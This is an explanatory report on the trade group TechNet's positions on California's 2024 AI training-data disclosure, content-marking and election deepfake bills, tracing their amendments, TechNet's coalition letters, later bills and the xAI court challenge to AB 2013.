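# TechNet's positions on California's 2024 AI transparency and election deepfake laws

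## TechNet and the five California bills of 2024

TechNet is a national trade group of technology companies that lobbies Congress and state legislatures. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed five bills on the transparency of artificial intelligence (AI) and on election deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. TechNet opposed AB 2013, which makes AI developers describe their training data (the material their systems learn from), and AB 2655, which makes large online platforms block or label deceptive election content. It opposed SB 942, on marking AI-generated content, until late August 2024, when it became neutral. It co-signed a letter that presented AB 2355, which requires a notice on political advertisements made with AI, as the better election bill. In July 2024, Senate Judiciary Committee staff did not list TechNet among the opponents of AB 2839,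 which forbids the malicious spread of deceptive election material.

"AB" marks a bill that began in the Assembly, the lower house, and "SB" one that began in the Senate.

| Bill | Author | Who must do what | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 | Jacqui Irwin | Developers of generative AI must post a summary of their training data online, from 1 January 2026 | 28 September 2024 |
| SB 942 | Josh Becker | Makers of widely used generative AI must offer a free detection tool and put disclosures in the content their systems produce | 19 September 2024 |
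| AB 2655 | Marc Berman | Large online platforms must block some materially deceptive election content near an election, label other such content and let users report it | 17 September 2024 |
| AB 2839 | Gail Pellerin | People, committees and other entities must not knowingly and maliciously distribute election communications with materially deceptive content, from 120 days before an election and in some cases until 60 days after it | 17 September 2024 |
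| AB 2355 | Wendy Carrillo | Political committees must say so when AI has generated or substantially altered their advertisements | 17 September 2024 |

The two transparency laws apply to companies that make generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. AB 2013 covers systems offered to Californians, free or paid, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 2013* (2024). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024) is narrower and applies to a "covered provider", the maker of a publicly accessible generative AI system with over one million monthly visitors or users.

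AB 2655 imposes duties on social networks, search engines and similar services with at least one million California users in the past year. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2655 (Berman)* (2024) gives that threshold and defines "materially deceptive content" as digitally made or altered media that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. AB 2839 and AB 2355 mostly concern the people who make and distribute campaign material.

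### The organisation and its partners

TechNet calls itself a "national, bipartisan network of technology CEOs and senior executives" in *We are the Voice of American Innovation*. Its members range from startups to some of the world's largest companies, and it has offices in ten places, two of them in California, Sacramento and Silicon Valley. *Linda Moore*, TechNet's profile of its president and chief executive, puts its membership at nearly 100 companies.

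In October 2024, in slides for a Colorado legislative task force on AI, TechNet (2024) named Google, Meta, Amazon, Intuit and DoorDash among its members that were using AI. TechNet announced that OpenAI and Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models, joined in the same round of new members, and that Anthropic joined in another. By mid-2026, TechNet counted the chief legal officers of Google and Amazon among its leading executives. The membership therefore includes companies that build generative AI and others that run large platforms, and the five bills affected them differently.

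TechNet said that in 2024 it worked on 761 bills in California and 44 other states, Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia, and tracked another 2,240. It counted 465 AI bills in that total, up 588 percent from the year before.

In 2024, Dylan Hoffman, TechNet's executive director for California and the Southwest, spoke for the group in Sacramento. By October 2025, Robert Boykin held the post and was issuing TechNet's statements on Newsom's vetoes.

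KQED's *The Legislature's Top Expert on Tech is Taking on the Industry* reports that TechNet named AB 2013's author, Irwin, a former engineer, its "Legislator of the Year" in 2017. Even so, Irwin's votes since 2015 had matched TechNet's position on only 28 percent of bills.

On these bills TechNet worked mainly with four other groups:

- The California Chamber of Commerce, which represents business generally, opposed AB 2013, SB 942 and AB 2655 alongside TechNet.
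- The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group of internet and communications companies, opposed SB 942 and AB 2655 and supported AB 2355.
- NetChoice, a trade group of online businesses, opposed SB 942 and AB 2655.
- The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) opposed AB 2655, asked for changes to AB 2013 and supported AB 2355.

TechNet's other allies varied by bill. Bankers, insurers and a land title association sided with it on AB 2013, since the early bill reached well beyond technology companies. On AB 2655, the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed the ACLU's California lobbying arm, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and Oakland Privacy (a local civil liberties group) among the opponents. Oakland Privacy had backed AB 2013 over TechNet's objections, but took the same side as TechNet on both AB 2655 and AB 2355.

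### The 2024 session

The five bills were among many AI measures in the 2023-24 session. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *2023-24 Legislative Bill Summary* lists 35 under AI, not counting AB 2655 and AB 2839, which went through other committees. The best known was SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill to impose safety duties on developers of the most powerful AI models. TechNet joined a Chamber-led coalition against it, arguing among other things that the matter belonged to the federal government. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, described fierce debate within the technology industry before the veto. TechNet supported Senator Steve Padilla's SB 893, which would have set up a state hub for AI research and widened access to computing power.

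Newsom signed 17 AI bills within about a month, according to *AB 2013* (2024), a client note from the law firm Perkins Coie. TechNet gave the same number to the Colorado task force and pointed out that no other state had enacted as many. It listed two notable "enacted" bills, SB 896, on the state's own use of generative AI, and AB 2885, which sets a common definition of AI, but none of the five bills covered in this section. TechNet also wrote that the governor, in vetoing SB 1047, had recognised a "tremendous risk" to the state's economy and its technology industry.

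TechNet was more willing to endorse federal bills. On 19 September 2024, the day Newsom signed SB 942, it endorsed seven bills in Congress. Moore said the bills would support AI research and the workforce and "help prevent misuse and deepfakes".

### How a bill moves, and where a lobby group comes in

A California bill goes first to one or more policy committees, which judge its substance, and then to an appropriations committee, which reviews its cost to the state. If these committees approve it, the full house votes on it and the other house repeats the process. If the second house amends the bill, the first must vote on whether to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill.

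Berman introduced AB 2655 on 14 February 2024. The Assembly's elections, judiciary and appropriations committees passed it in turn, and the full Assembly approved it 56 to 1. In the Senate, it cleared the elections committee on 18 June and the judiciary committee on 2 July. According to the bill-tracking service FastDemocracy, the appropriations committee then moved it to the "suspense file", where costly bills wait for a later decision. Bills can fail there, as SB 970, another AI bill that year, did. The committee released AB 2655 on 15 August by 5 votes to 2. According to LegiScan's *Votes*, the Senate passed it 31 to 9 on 27 August, and the Assembly concurred 59 to 8 the next day. Judging by the versions Plural Policy lists, legislators had amended it eight times by then.

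A lobby group can put its view on record at almost every step. It usually does so in a position letter, which states the group's stance on a bill and often has several signatures. Before a hearing, groups send these letters to the committee, and its staff write a committee analysis that explains the bill and lists the registered supporters and opponents. TechNet (2024) sent a position letter on SB 942 at the bill's first stage, writing on 9 April to Thomas Umberg, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee. After the bill had crossed to the Assembly, TechNet (2024) wrote on 11 June to the chairs of two committees there.

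Hearings leave little room for argument. At the start of the 2 July 2024 hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), the chair, Ash Kalra, allowed each side two main witnesses, with about two minutes each. Everyone else could give only a name, an organisation and a position. Most of a group's reasoning is therefore in its letters.

TechNet's *Floor Alert* (2024), the kind of short notice that groups circulate to legislators before a floor vote, opposes SB 942 as amended on 16 May. In September, after the legislature had passed AB 2655, the Chamber and several technology associations asked Newsom to veto it.

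### What the stances mean

Plain *support* and *oppose* need little explanation. Between them lie three positions that leave room to bargain:

- *Support if amended*: the group backs a bill's aim and makes its full support depend on named changes.
- *Oppose unless amended*: the group is against the bill but says it would drop its opposition if legislators made named changes.
- *Neutral*: the group neither supports nor opposes the bill, often after amendments have met some of its objections.

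In their analysis of AB 2013 for the hearing of 30 April 2024, which CalMatters reproduces, committee staff listed TechNet and seven other groups under "oppose unless amended". They listed only Chamber of Progress, a separate technology industry group, as an outright opponent. News coverage, however, described TechNet simply as an opponent.

TechNet moved to a neutral position on SB 942 but did not endorse it. In its 24 August letter to Becker withdrawing its opposition, TechNet (2024) still said the bill would "require significant investment". The Chamber, CCIA and NetChoice also signed the letter.

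AB 2355 is the only one of the five bills for which TechNet appears in registered support. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2355 (Wendy Carrillo)* (2024) lists TechNet, CCIA and SIIA as supporters and no opposition received.

### How far the record goes

TechNet led the coalition on SB 942. It sent the letters on its own letterhead, opened them in its own name and asked other groups to join, so they are the best evidence of how TechNet itself made its case. The coalition letter on AB 2013 came from the Chamber, as the committee's staff noted, and TechNet was one of the groups behind it. On AB 2655, TechNet signed joint letters with other trade associations. A group that signs a letter publicly accepts its text but may care about some points far more than others, and a phrase from a Chamber letter is not a quotation from TechNet.

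The dated letters and registered lists show what TechNet was willing to say publicly, to whom and when, but they can lag behind a bill's amendments. When AB 2355 reached the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, its author had just narrowed it, and staff warned that groups had not had a chance to update their positions. Each letter has to be read against the version of the bill in print on its date. AB 2655 changed eight times, so an objection from April may concern language that was gone by August.

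There is little public evidence of private negotiations. TechNet's August letter on SB 942 thanked Becker for "thoughtful dialogue", which shows that talks took place, but it does not say who offered what. Disagreements among TechNet's members are just as hard to see because TechNet states its positions as a group. Google and Meta are members, but this does not prove that either company asked for a particular letter or agreed with all of it.

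It is even harder to tell who caused an amendment. In July 2024 Berman agreed to several changes to AB 2655 after the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff laid out constitutional and privacy problems with it. Trade associations and civil liberties groups had also complained about the bill. An amendment that matches a TechNet request may therefore reflect TechNet's influence, but it could equally have come from the staff or another group.

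The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2839 (Pellerin)* (2024) lists five opponents, among them the Motion Picture Association and two satellite television companies, but does not list TechNet as an opponent or a supporter. This silence is weak evidence of TechNet's position. It may have had no objection to the bill, or it may have objected but chosen to focus on AB 2655, which put the duties directly on platforms.

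## Disclosing training data: TechNet's opposition to AB 2013

Irwin introduced AB 2013 on 31 January 2024 as a bill requiring AI developers to disclose five facts about each dataset they used. On 22 April she amended it to require eleven. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee heard the amended bill on 30 April, when TechNet's recorded position was "oppose unless amended".

### What the April bill required

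Developers would have had to describe, on their own websites by 1 January 2026, every dataset behind an AI system offered to Californians. The committee's analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, lists what they had to give for each one:

- its source or owner, and whether the developer had bought or licensed it
- how it served the system's purpose
- the number of data points, with estimates for datasets that kept changing
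- a definition of each category of data point, with the format and sample values
- whether it held material under copyright, trademark or patent, or was entirely in the public domain
- whether it held personal information, or consumer information grouped so that no individual could be identified
- any cleaning or processing, and the reason for it
- when the data was collected, and whether collection was continuing
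- when the developer first and last used it.

Developers also had to disclose any use of synthetic data, which is artificial data that imitates the statistical patterns of real data.

These duties went well beyond chatbots because the bill defined AI to include systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. That definition would probably have covered the software that suggests programmes to Netflix viewers, which committee staff used as an example of predictive AI. The bill exempted only systems whose sole purpose was security.

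### The coalition's case

The California Chamber of Commerce wrote the industry coalition's letter, and TechNet joined it. The coalition wanted four changes:

- a clear definition of "training", and a bill limited to high-risk systems
- a narrower definition of "developer", which it called vague and too broad
- an exemption for systems already in use when the law took effect
- an explicit bar on private lawsuits.

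Limiting the bill to high-risk systems would have exempted many ordinary products. The coalition argued in June that disclosures about low-risk AI would burden businesses "for little to no benefit to the public". It gave a system that performs a narrow procedural task as an example of low-risk AI. In its summary of the joint position, SIIA added that broad disclosure rules could tire consumers and burden businesses already subject to several sets of regulations.

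The coalition's other main worry was trade secrets. It argued that developers compete partly through their choice of data and that a rival could learn from a published list. Ronak Daylami, the Chamber's policy advocate, told the committee that the selection of datasets for a model "is itself proprietary", according to KQED.

The coalition also doubted that the disclosures would help anyone judge a product. A model can train on suitable data and still do badly at a particular task.

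### Irwin's case and the committee's replies

Irwin, whom TechNet named "Legislator of the Year" in 2017, argued that companies were adopting AI faster than consumers were coming to trust it. She said that if people knew what data a system had learned from, they could compare products and guard against their weaknesses. She told CalMatters that her interest grew after she heard a doctors' group discuss using AI to dispense medication. She compared a system trained on a narrow group of patients to a drug trial that enrolled only white suburban men.

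Her example partly addresses the coalition's point about performance. A doctor could not learn from a dataset summary how well a system works, but might learn that the data left out patients like their own, which is a good reason to test the system before relying on it.

Oakland Privacy was more concerned with data that companies had taken without permission. It cited Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that had gathered almost 20 billion images from social media against the platforms' rules. It argued that disclosure would help expose such companies while lawmakers and courts decided what to allow. It also warned that, because the bill set no rules on format, developers might publish documents that only a trained engineer could use.

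Committee staff agreed with the coalition that testing and validating a model are not fundamental to training it, and suggested that Irwin move those duties elsewhere in the bill. They did not address the coalition's request for a high-risk limit. They called the definition of "developer" broad but not vague, because it covered anyone who produced or substantially modified a system.

The staff saw no reason to give older systems a general exemption from a consumer protection bill. But they accepted that some developers might have no record of when they first and last used a dataset, and suggested a narrow exemption for that item. The bill had no enforcement provisions of its own, and the staff expected it to be enforced under California's Unfair Competition Law. They did not think a bill needed to list things it did not authorise, such as private lawsuits.

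The staff made their largest concession on trade secrets. They wrote that each disclosed fact might be harmless alone, but a competitor might combine them to work out exactly what data a developer had used. They proposed replacing the description of each dataset with a "high-level summary" of the datasets as a whole.

### How the text changed

The committee approved the bill with that amendment, which appeared in the 2 May text. The bill kept all eleven items, including the sample values, but now let a developer address them for its datasets as a group. The same amendments redefined AI as an "engineered or machine-based system that varies in its level of autonomy".

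In a letter quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee staff's analysis for the 25 June hearing, the coalition complained that the bill's definition of artificial intelligence could capture even simple statistical models. It asked for the definition to require that a system be capable of "operating with varying levels of autonomy", in line with the definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The bill had contained nearly the same words since 2 May. The coalition had probably carried this complaint over from an earlier draft. It had updated other parts of the letter, because its account of "training" included the phrase "by the developer", which was added to the bill only on 17 June.

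The 17 June amendments made several concessions, as the successive versions on CalMatters show. Developers could give the number of data points in general ranges and no longer had to make separate disclosures for datasets they had merged. For systems available before 2025, they only had to use information "reasonably available" to them, but if they found none, they had to explain how they had searched.

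On 19 August the Senate narrowed the bill to generative AI. It also removed sample values and the date of last use from the required disclosures. Developers no longer had to fully describe how they cleaned or processed the data, only to state whether they had done so and why. The final text is in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024).

| What the coalition asked for | What the enacted law does | Result |
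|---|---|---|
| Narrow "training" | Still counts testing, validating and fine-tuning by the developer | Refused |
| Cover only high-risk systems | Covers generative AI at any level of risk | Refused |
| Narrow "developer" | Leaves out those who build systems only for affiliated companies or a hospital's medical staff, but keeps those who substantially modify a system for the public | Partly met |
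| Exempt systems already in use | Exempts systems released before 1 January 2022 | Partly met |
| Bar private lawsuits | Does not mention them | Refused |
| Protect trade secrets | Accepts a high-level summary, but has no trade-secret exception | Partly met |
| Add autonomy to the definition of AI (June) | Includes it, as the bill had since 2 May | Already met |

The exemption for older systems is much smaller than the one the coalition wanted. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the cut-off exempts few of the best-known products. The August text also dropped the "reasonably available" allowance, which left developers of systems from 2022 to 2024 with less protection on this point than the June text gave them.

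Limiting the bill to generative AI was a real concession, but it divided systems differently from the high-risk test. The bill covers a chatbot that writes party invitations but not a model that only scores loan applicants, although a mistake in scoring has more serious consequences. The limit was also a setback for some of the bill's supporters. The California Labor Federation had backed the bill partly because of AI used in hiring, and a medical system that only predicts doses, close to the case that first interested Irwin, would now fall outside it.

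The duties of companies that adapt another firm's model are less clear. According to the Assembly's final analysis, the amendments put the disclosure duty only on a system's original developer, even if someone else later fine-tunes the system (trains it further for a particular use). But the statute defines a developer to include anyone who "substantially modifies" a system for the public, and it counts fine-tuning as a modification if it materially changes how the system performs. On a plain reading, a company that fine-tunes a system to that extent must describe the data it used to do so.

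### TechNet's last recorded position

The Senate's floor analysis of 28 June listed eleven opponents. The analysis of 20 August, written the day after the last amendments, listed three: TechNet, SIIA and Chamber of Progress. The bankers, the insurers and the California Chamber of Commerce were no longer listed, although the staff's introduction still named the California Chamber as an opponent. The bill's limit to generative AI is a likely reason the bankers and insurers were gone, since much of the AI they use is predictive.

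TechNet's last recorded stance is therefore opposition. The floor analysis does not distinguish outright opponents from those who would accept an amended bill, so TechNet's position may still have been "oppose unless amended", as SIIA's was in the Assembly's final analysis. TechNet withdrew its opposition to SB 942 four days later, but the legislative record of AB 2013 contains no withdrawal. That record also cannot show whether TechNet asked Newsom for a veto, because staff wrote the last analysis before the bill reached the governor on 5 September.

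If TechNet hoped to stop the bill, it had little support left in the Legislature:

| Vote in 2024 | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly privacy committee, 30 April | 8 | 1 |
| Assembly, 20 May | 56 | 8 |
| Senate Judiciary Committee, 25 June | 10 | 1 |
| Senate, 26 August | 38 | 0 |
| Assembly, on the Senate's amendments, 27 August | 75 | 0 |

Newsom signed the bill on 28 September 2024.

### AB 412: defending the law against a stricter one

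Within six months TechNet was defending AB 2013. In 2025 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had chaired the committee that amended AB 2013, proposed AB 412. It would require generative AI developers to document the copyrighted works in their training data and identify the owners. Copyright owners could request a list of their own works in the data, and sue for at least $1,000 per violation if the developer failed to comply.

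Daylami wrote CCIA's opposition letter of 11 March 2025, *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan) Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on behalf of five groups, including TechNet, represented by Jose Torres. The groups argued that AB 412 would upset the "careful balance" of AB 2013, which had protected confidentiality by requiring summaries. They credited that balance to amendments agreed in the Assembly privacy committee, and urged legislators to see how AB 2013 worked before passing another law.

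They also argued that developers could not comply with AB 412. Copyright arises as soon as someone writes or records an original work, even a social media post, and no reliable machine-readable database links works to their owners. A developer would have to make billions of judgements about ownership and could face penalties for honest mistakes.

TechNet signed another letter on 8 July, when the coalition had grown to nine groups. The letter, also published by CCIA, repeated the defence of AB 2013 so closely that it still described the law as less than six months old, although Newsom had signed it more than nine months earlier.

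The letters weaken the trade-secret objection to AB 2013 as enacted, because TechNet had now endorsed the view that summaries balance openness and confidentiality. It had still been listed as an opponent in August 2024, more than three months after the committee's "high-level summary" amendment. The letters do not prove that TechNet had come to like the law, since a group can oppose a law and later prefer it to something stricter.

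AB 412 was still pending in the summer of 2026. According to LegiScan's *CA AB412*, a Senate committee approved it on 23 June, and another vote on 3 August placed it on the suspense file.

### The trade-secret claim in court

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a much harder line than the coalition's 2025 letters. On 29 December 2025, three days before the first disclosures were due, it sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. It called AB 2013 a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would give competitors a roadmap to its models, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. In January xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the state enforcing the law while the case continued.

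xAI made three constitutional claims. It first argued that the law took its property without compensation. The legal research group LawAI explains that information is a trade secret if a company has kept it secret and gains a competitive advantage from doing so, and that the Supreme Court held in 1984 that the Constitution can protect trade secrets as property. xAI also claimed that the law violated the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and that the law's terms were too vague.

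Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on 4 March 2026. He accepted that training data could in principle be a trade secret, but found that xAI had not shown its datasets or methods to be uniquely sensitive compared with its competitors', according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". On the free speech claim, MLex (2026) quotes him as seeing a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but an injunction requires that success be likely.

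Two other developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, both TechNet members, had by then complied by posting disclosures without going to court, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator*. This suggests that a developer can publish a summary without revealing what it most wants to protect, though two companies may not represent the whole industry.

The summaries may be tolerable because they reveal so little. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's chatbot, Grok, trained on a particular drawing. A summary might name a source and a collection period to check, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

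In April 2024, the coalition was objecting to a bill that required sample values and a separate description of every dataset, and committee staff had agreed that competitors might exploit that much detail. The ruling and the disclosures since January 2026 concern a milder law, so they don't show that the coalition was wrong then. They do count against the claim that even a high-level summary destroys trade secrets, at least until a company can show a court what it would lose.

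xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The state asked the court to uphold Bernal's decision, citing "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. xAI pressed for a reversal on 18 November 2026, and ten days later the court had not published a decision.

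## Marking AI-generated content: from opposition to neutrality on SB 942

SB 942 concerns the images, video and audio that AI systems produce, while AB 2013 concerns the data that goes into them. Becker introduced SB 942 on 17 January 2024. TechNet opposed it that spring and became neutral in August. By June 2026, TechNet was offering conditional support for a bill to revise the law.

### What the spring bill required

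TechNet's first letter, dated 9 April, concerned the text of 20 March. Staff summarised that text for a hearing on 16 April in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024). It applied to businesses whose generative AI systems had averaged over one million monthly visitors or users in the past year. Each of them had to:

- offer a public detection tool that could tell whether its own system had made a piece of text, image, video or audio
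- put a clear, unavoidable notice on AI-generated text, images and video
- put an imperceptible, machine-readable mark in AI-generated images, audio and video
- forbid licensees to remove these marks, and cut off any licensee it had reason to believe had done so
- register with the state's Department of Technology, which could charge a fee and would publish links to the detection tools.

The attorney general could seek $5,000 per violation, and each day of non-compliance counted as a new one.

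### How a hidden mark works

Later versions of the bill call the imperceptible mark a "latent disclosure." It can be stored in a file's metadata, the information saved alongside the picture or sound, or in the content itself as a watermark.

The June 2024 version of SB 942, reproduced in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), required the mark on an AI-generated image to give the name of the AI system's provider, the system's name and version, the time and date, the parts of the image that AI had made, and a unique identifier. A small image may not have room for all this, so the provider could instead embed a link to a permanent web page. The link is short enough to repeat many times across the image, so some copies may survive cropping.

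The user then posts the picture. A viewer who doubts that it is real uploads it to the provider's detection tool, which looks for the mark and reports which system made the picture and when. The tool must not reveal anything that identifies the user.

Committee staff also suggested that a provider whose system runs entirely online could check uploads against a record of everything the system has produced, perhaps stored as hashes (short codes computed from each file). A hash of this kind matches only an exact copy, so it would not identify an edited picture.

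The viewer learns little if the tool finds nothing, because the tool only has to recognise its own provider's output. Another company's system could still have generated the flooded street.

### TechNet's objections and the text in print

In its April letter, TechNet (2024) agreed with the aim of marking AI-generated content but called the bill's standards "technically infeasible and impossible". It raised five objections, some of which matched the bill's provisions better than others.

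TechNet wanted California to wait for federal standards. President Biden had ordered the Commerce Department to identify standards and methods for labelling and detecting synthetic content, and TechNet preferred national rules based on that work to different rules in each state. In the meantime, it wanted lawmakers to put "disclosure" first and leave watermarking until the technology had matured. Senate staff thought the federal work would help providers comply with the bill. But the order only called for a study of standards, so California could have waited a long time for binding rules. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The largest providers also faced a duty to mark AI-generated content under the European Union's AI Act.

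The March bill required a hidden mark only in images, audio and video, although TechNet objected that "there isn't a program that can watermark text". Text needed a visible notice, which can be an ordinary sentence. TechNet was right that text was difficult, but the bigger problem was the detection tool, which had to recognise the provider's own text. Without a hidden mark, a provider would have to keep records of its output or guess from the writing style. Oakland Privacy pointed out that one detector that relied on style had judged parts of the United States Constitution very likely to be AI-generated.

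TechNet also argued that marks were unreliable. It cited University of Maryland researchers who had broken every watermarking method then available and had put false marks on images. Staff in both houses agreed that people could remove marks. The bill, however, required marks to be hard to remove only "to the extent technically feasible", so providers did not have to make them unbreakable. Forgery was a more serious gap, because a false mark can discredit a genuine photograph and the bill did nothing to prevent that.

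The fourth objection concerned the bill's "standards for large online platforms". TechNet wrote that a platform could not reliably detect content made with another company's tools. The bill's March text contained no standards for platforms, though AB 3211, a provenance bill by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks that failed in 2024, did. TechNet may have reused a passage written about AB 3211, since its subject line wrongly named Wicks as SB 942's author.

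Finally, TechNet called the registry redundant because the bill already required providers to publish their detection tools on their own websites, which was a fair reading of the text. The Senate removed the registry and its fee on 16 May, as the amended text in the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) shows.

TechNet changed its arguments only slightly after that. Its floor alert on the May text dropped the section on the registry but still said that no program could watermark text. In a letter of 11 June, TechNet (2024) called text watermarking "still in its infancy" and compliance "nearly impossible", and no longer asked legislators to remove the references to text. The letter still described the bill as creating a registry, almost four weeks after the Senate had taken it out. It also repeated the passage on platforms and the hope, first expressed in April,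 of suggesting amendments "soon".

### Becker's case

Becker argued that AI-generated content was becoming impossible to tell from real content, and that deepfake pornography and fabricated political messages were already serious threats. He accepted that bad actors could defeat watermarks but did not think this was "crucial enough to abandon transparency efforts". He said marks would still give "a measure of protection against harm".

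The two sides were partly judging the marks by different standards. The Maryland results showed that marks fail when someone attacks them. Becker wanted the largest providers to mark their output routinely, which can help viewers even if a determined forger can defeat the marks.

In July 2023, Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and two other companies had already made similar promises to the White House. They said they would develop marks for AI-generated audio and visual content, and tools to check whether their own systems had made it. Those promises are hard to reconcile with the word "impossible", at least for pictures and sound. They did not cover text, which supports TechNet on that point.

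By June the bill had two registered supporters, PERK Advocacy, which campaigns on children's educational rights, and Transparency Coalition.ai. Oakland Privacy supported the marks but not the detection tools, which it thought were too inaccurate for the state to endorse. It also warned that the tools would often flag the work of people writing in a second language as AI-generated. Assembly staff replied that a provider only had to recognise its own system's output, which would be easier because it knew exactly how it had marked that output.

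The staff saw SB 942 as the first step in a three-part plan. The next steps were to label genuine recordings and to make platforms display both kinds of label.

### From the March text to the enacted law

The Legislature amended the bill five more times after 20 March, on dates listed in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB942 Compare Versions* (2024). The table tracks the changes through the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 942* (2024).

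| Issue | TechNet's objection in its letters | Change from the March text | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Redundant | No registry or fee | 16 May |
| Text | Impossible, later "nearly impossible", to watermark | Text no longer named in the marking duties | 20 June |
| | | Marks and detection tool limited to images, video and audio | 19 August |
| Standards | Wait for federal ones | Hidden marks must follow widely accepted industry standards | 20 June |
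| Visible label | None | Users choose whether to include one | 20 June |
| User threshold | None | Still one million a month, but no longer a yearly average | 20 June |
| Licensing | None | Provider must revoke a licence within 72 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled the hidden marks | 20 June |
| | | 96 hours instead of 72 | 23 August |
| Enforcement | None | City attorneys and county counsel may also sue | 3 July |
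| Feasibility | Marks are unreliable | Marks must carry the required details only where "technically feasible" | 19 August |
| | | Only where "technically feasible and reasonable" | 23 August |
| Start date | None | 1 January 2026 | 19 August |
| Platforms | Cannot detect other companies' content | None needed, since no version put duties on platforms | |

Some changes made the bill stricter. In June, the Assembly amended the bill to require that marks be "extraordinarily difficult" to remove instead of just difficult, though still only as far as technology allowed. The July text let winning plaintiffs recover their legal costs.

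TechNet did not ask for a later start or easier licensing terms in its letters. Private talks or other groups may have prompted those concessions. The video game industry, for example, had its own concerns, and the August amendments exempted services that provide only games, television, films or similar material not made by users.

The California Legislature's final text of SB 942 required only a label that software could read, with a visible label added if the user wanted one. This is weaker than the press release for the signing may suggest. *Governor Signs Landmark AI Transparency Bill, Empowering Consumers to Identify AI-Generated Content*, from the Office of Senator Josh Becker, states that the law "requires large generative AI companies to label AI-generated content".

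### Why TechNet became neutral

TechNet withdrew its opposition on 24 August, the day after the last amendments. It said the amendments and the delayed start had eased its concerns about the requirements' feasibility and their "unintended impact on the integrity of the covered AI systems". The law would otherwise have applied from 1 January 2025, so the delay gave providers an extra year to prepare.

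TechNet had not raised the concern about integrity in April or June. The concern matches an amendment of 23 August that let providers limit access to their detection tools to prevent "demonstrable risks to the security or integrity" of their systems. A tool open to everyone could help outsiders probe the system behind it. TechNet or its members may have raised the concern in talks with Becker.

TechNet did not mention federal standards in the August letter, although the Legislature had conceded nothing on whether states should regulate. On this bill, TechNet seems to have cared more about whether companies could comply than about which government made the rules.

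### AB 853: new duties and a later start

In 2025 Wicks proposed AB 853, which addressed the other two steps of the plan. It delayed SB 942 until 2 August 2026 and added duties for large online platforms, websites that host AI models for download, and makers of cameras, phones and other recording devices.

That September, TechNet led a coalition urging legislators to vote no. It argued that the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft, was still developing its standards. In 2024 TechNet had wanted to wait for federal standards, but now it wanted lawmakers to let the industry develop its own. It also thought it was too early for new rules because SB 942 had not yet taken effect, an argument similar to its defense of AB 2013 against AB 412 that spring.

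TechNet had more specific complaints too:

- Amendments of 5 September had put new duties on platforms and hosting sites with little time for discussion.
- The bill did not make clear who was liable when someone altered marked content, or whether platforms were responsible for third-party content.
- Recording devices would have to embed provenance data by default, which TechNet called commercially impractical, especially for equipment sold to businesses.

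TechNet's old objection about platforms now applied to a bill, AB 853. But according to Becker's later account, AB 853 required platforms to read provenance data only if it followed widely adopted standards. Reading a standard mark is much easier than spotting unmarked content from another company's system, which TechNet had called infeasible in 2024.

AB 853, which became law over TechNet's opposition, added new duties and delayed SB 942's effective date by seven months from January 2026. By opposing the bill, TechNet was in effect prepared to give up the extra time to avoid the new duties.

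### SB 1000: conditional support

Becker introduced SB 1000 in February 2026 to revise the law before it took effect. By the hearing of 16 June, TechNet's position was "support if amended", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). TechNet praised the bill for favoring latent disclosures over "unfeasible manifest labeling requirements".

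This was close to a reversal, since in 2024 TechNet had wanted disclosure first and watermarking later. It never said what form the disclosure should take, but a notice that alerts consumers sounds more like a visible label than a hidden mark.

Becker had also changed his mind about visible labels, and now argued that they encourage people to assume that anything without a label is real. ForensicVB, a company that supported the bill, cited reports that offenders were labelling real images of child abuse as AI-generated to divert investigators. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, another group that wanted amendments, objected to losing the option of visible labels because they were the easiest for consumers to use.

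TechNet asked for three changes in June. The final text, published by CalMatters (2026), granted only part of what it wanted:

| TechNet's request | Final text |
|---|---|
| Exempt business-to-business uses, so that providers are not liable for what their customers generate | No such exemption |
| Let providers use limited operational data to maintain and improve their checking tools | Providers may collect and use personal information only as far as "strictly necessary" to comply, or to contact users who agree to it |
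| Make licensees directly responsible for complying | Licensees that receive a notice must fix the system or stop using it, and report back within 96 hours |

The last change came in the amendments of 21 August. A provider that learns of a violation can now send the licensee a notice instead of ending its licence, but must tell the attorney general if the licensee does not comply. The provider has no duty to monitor licensees.

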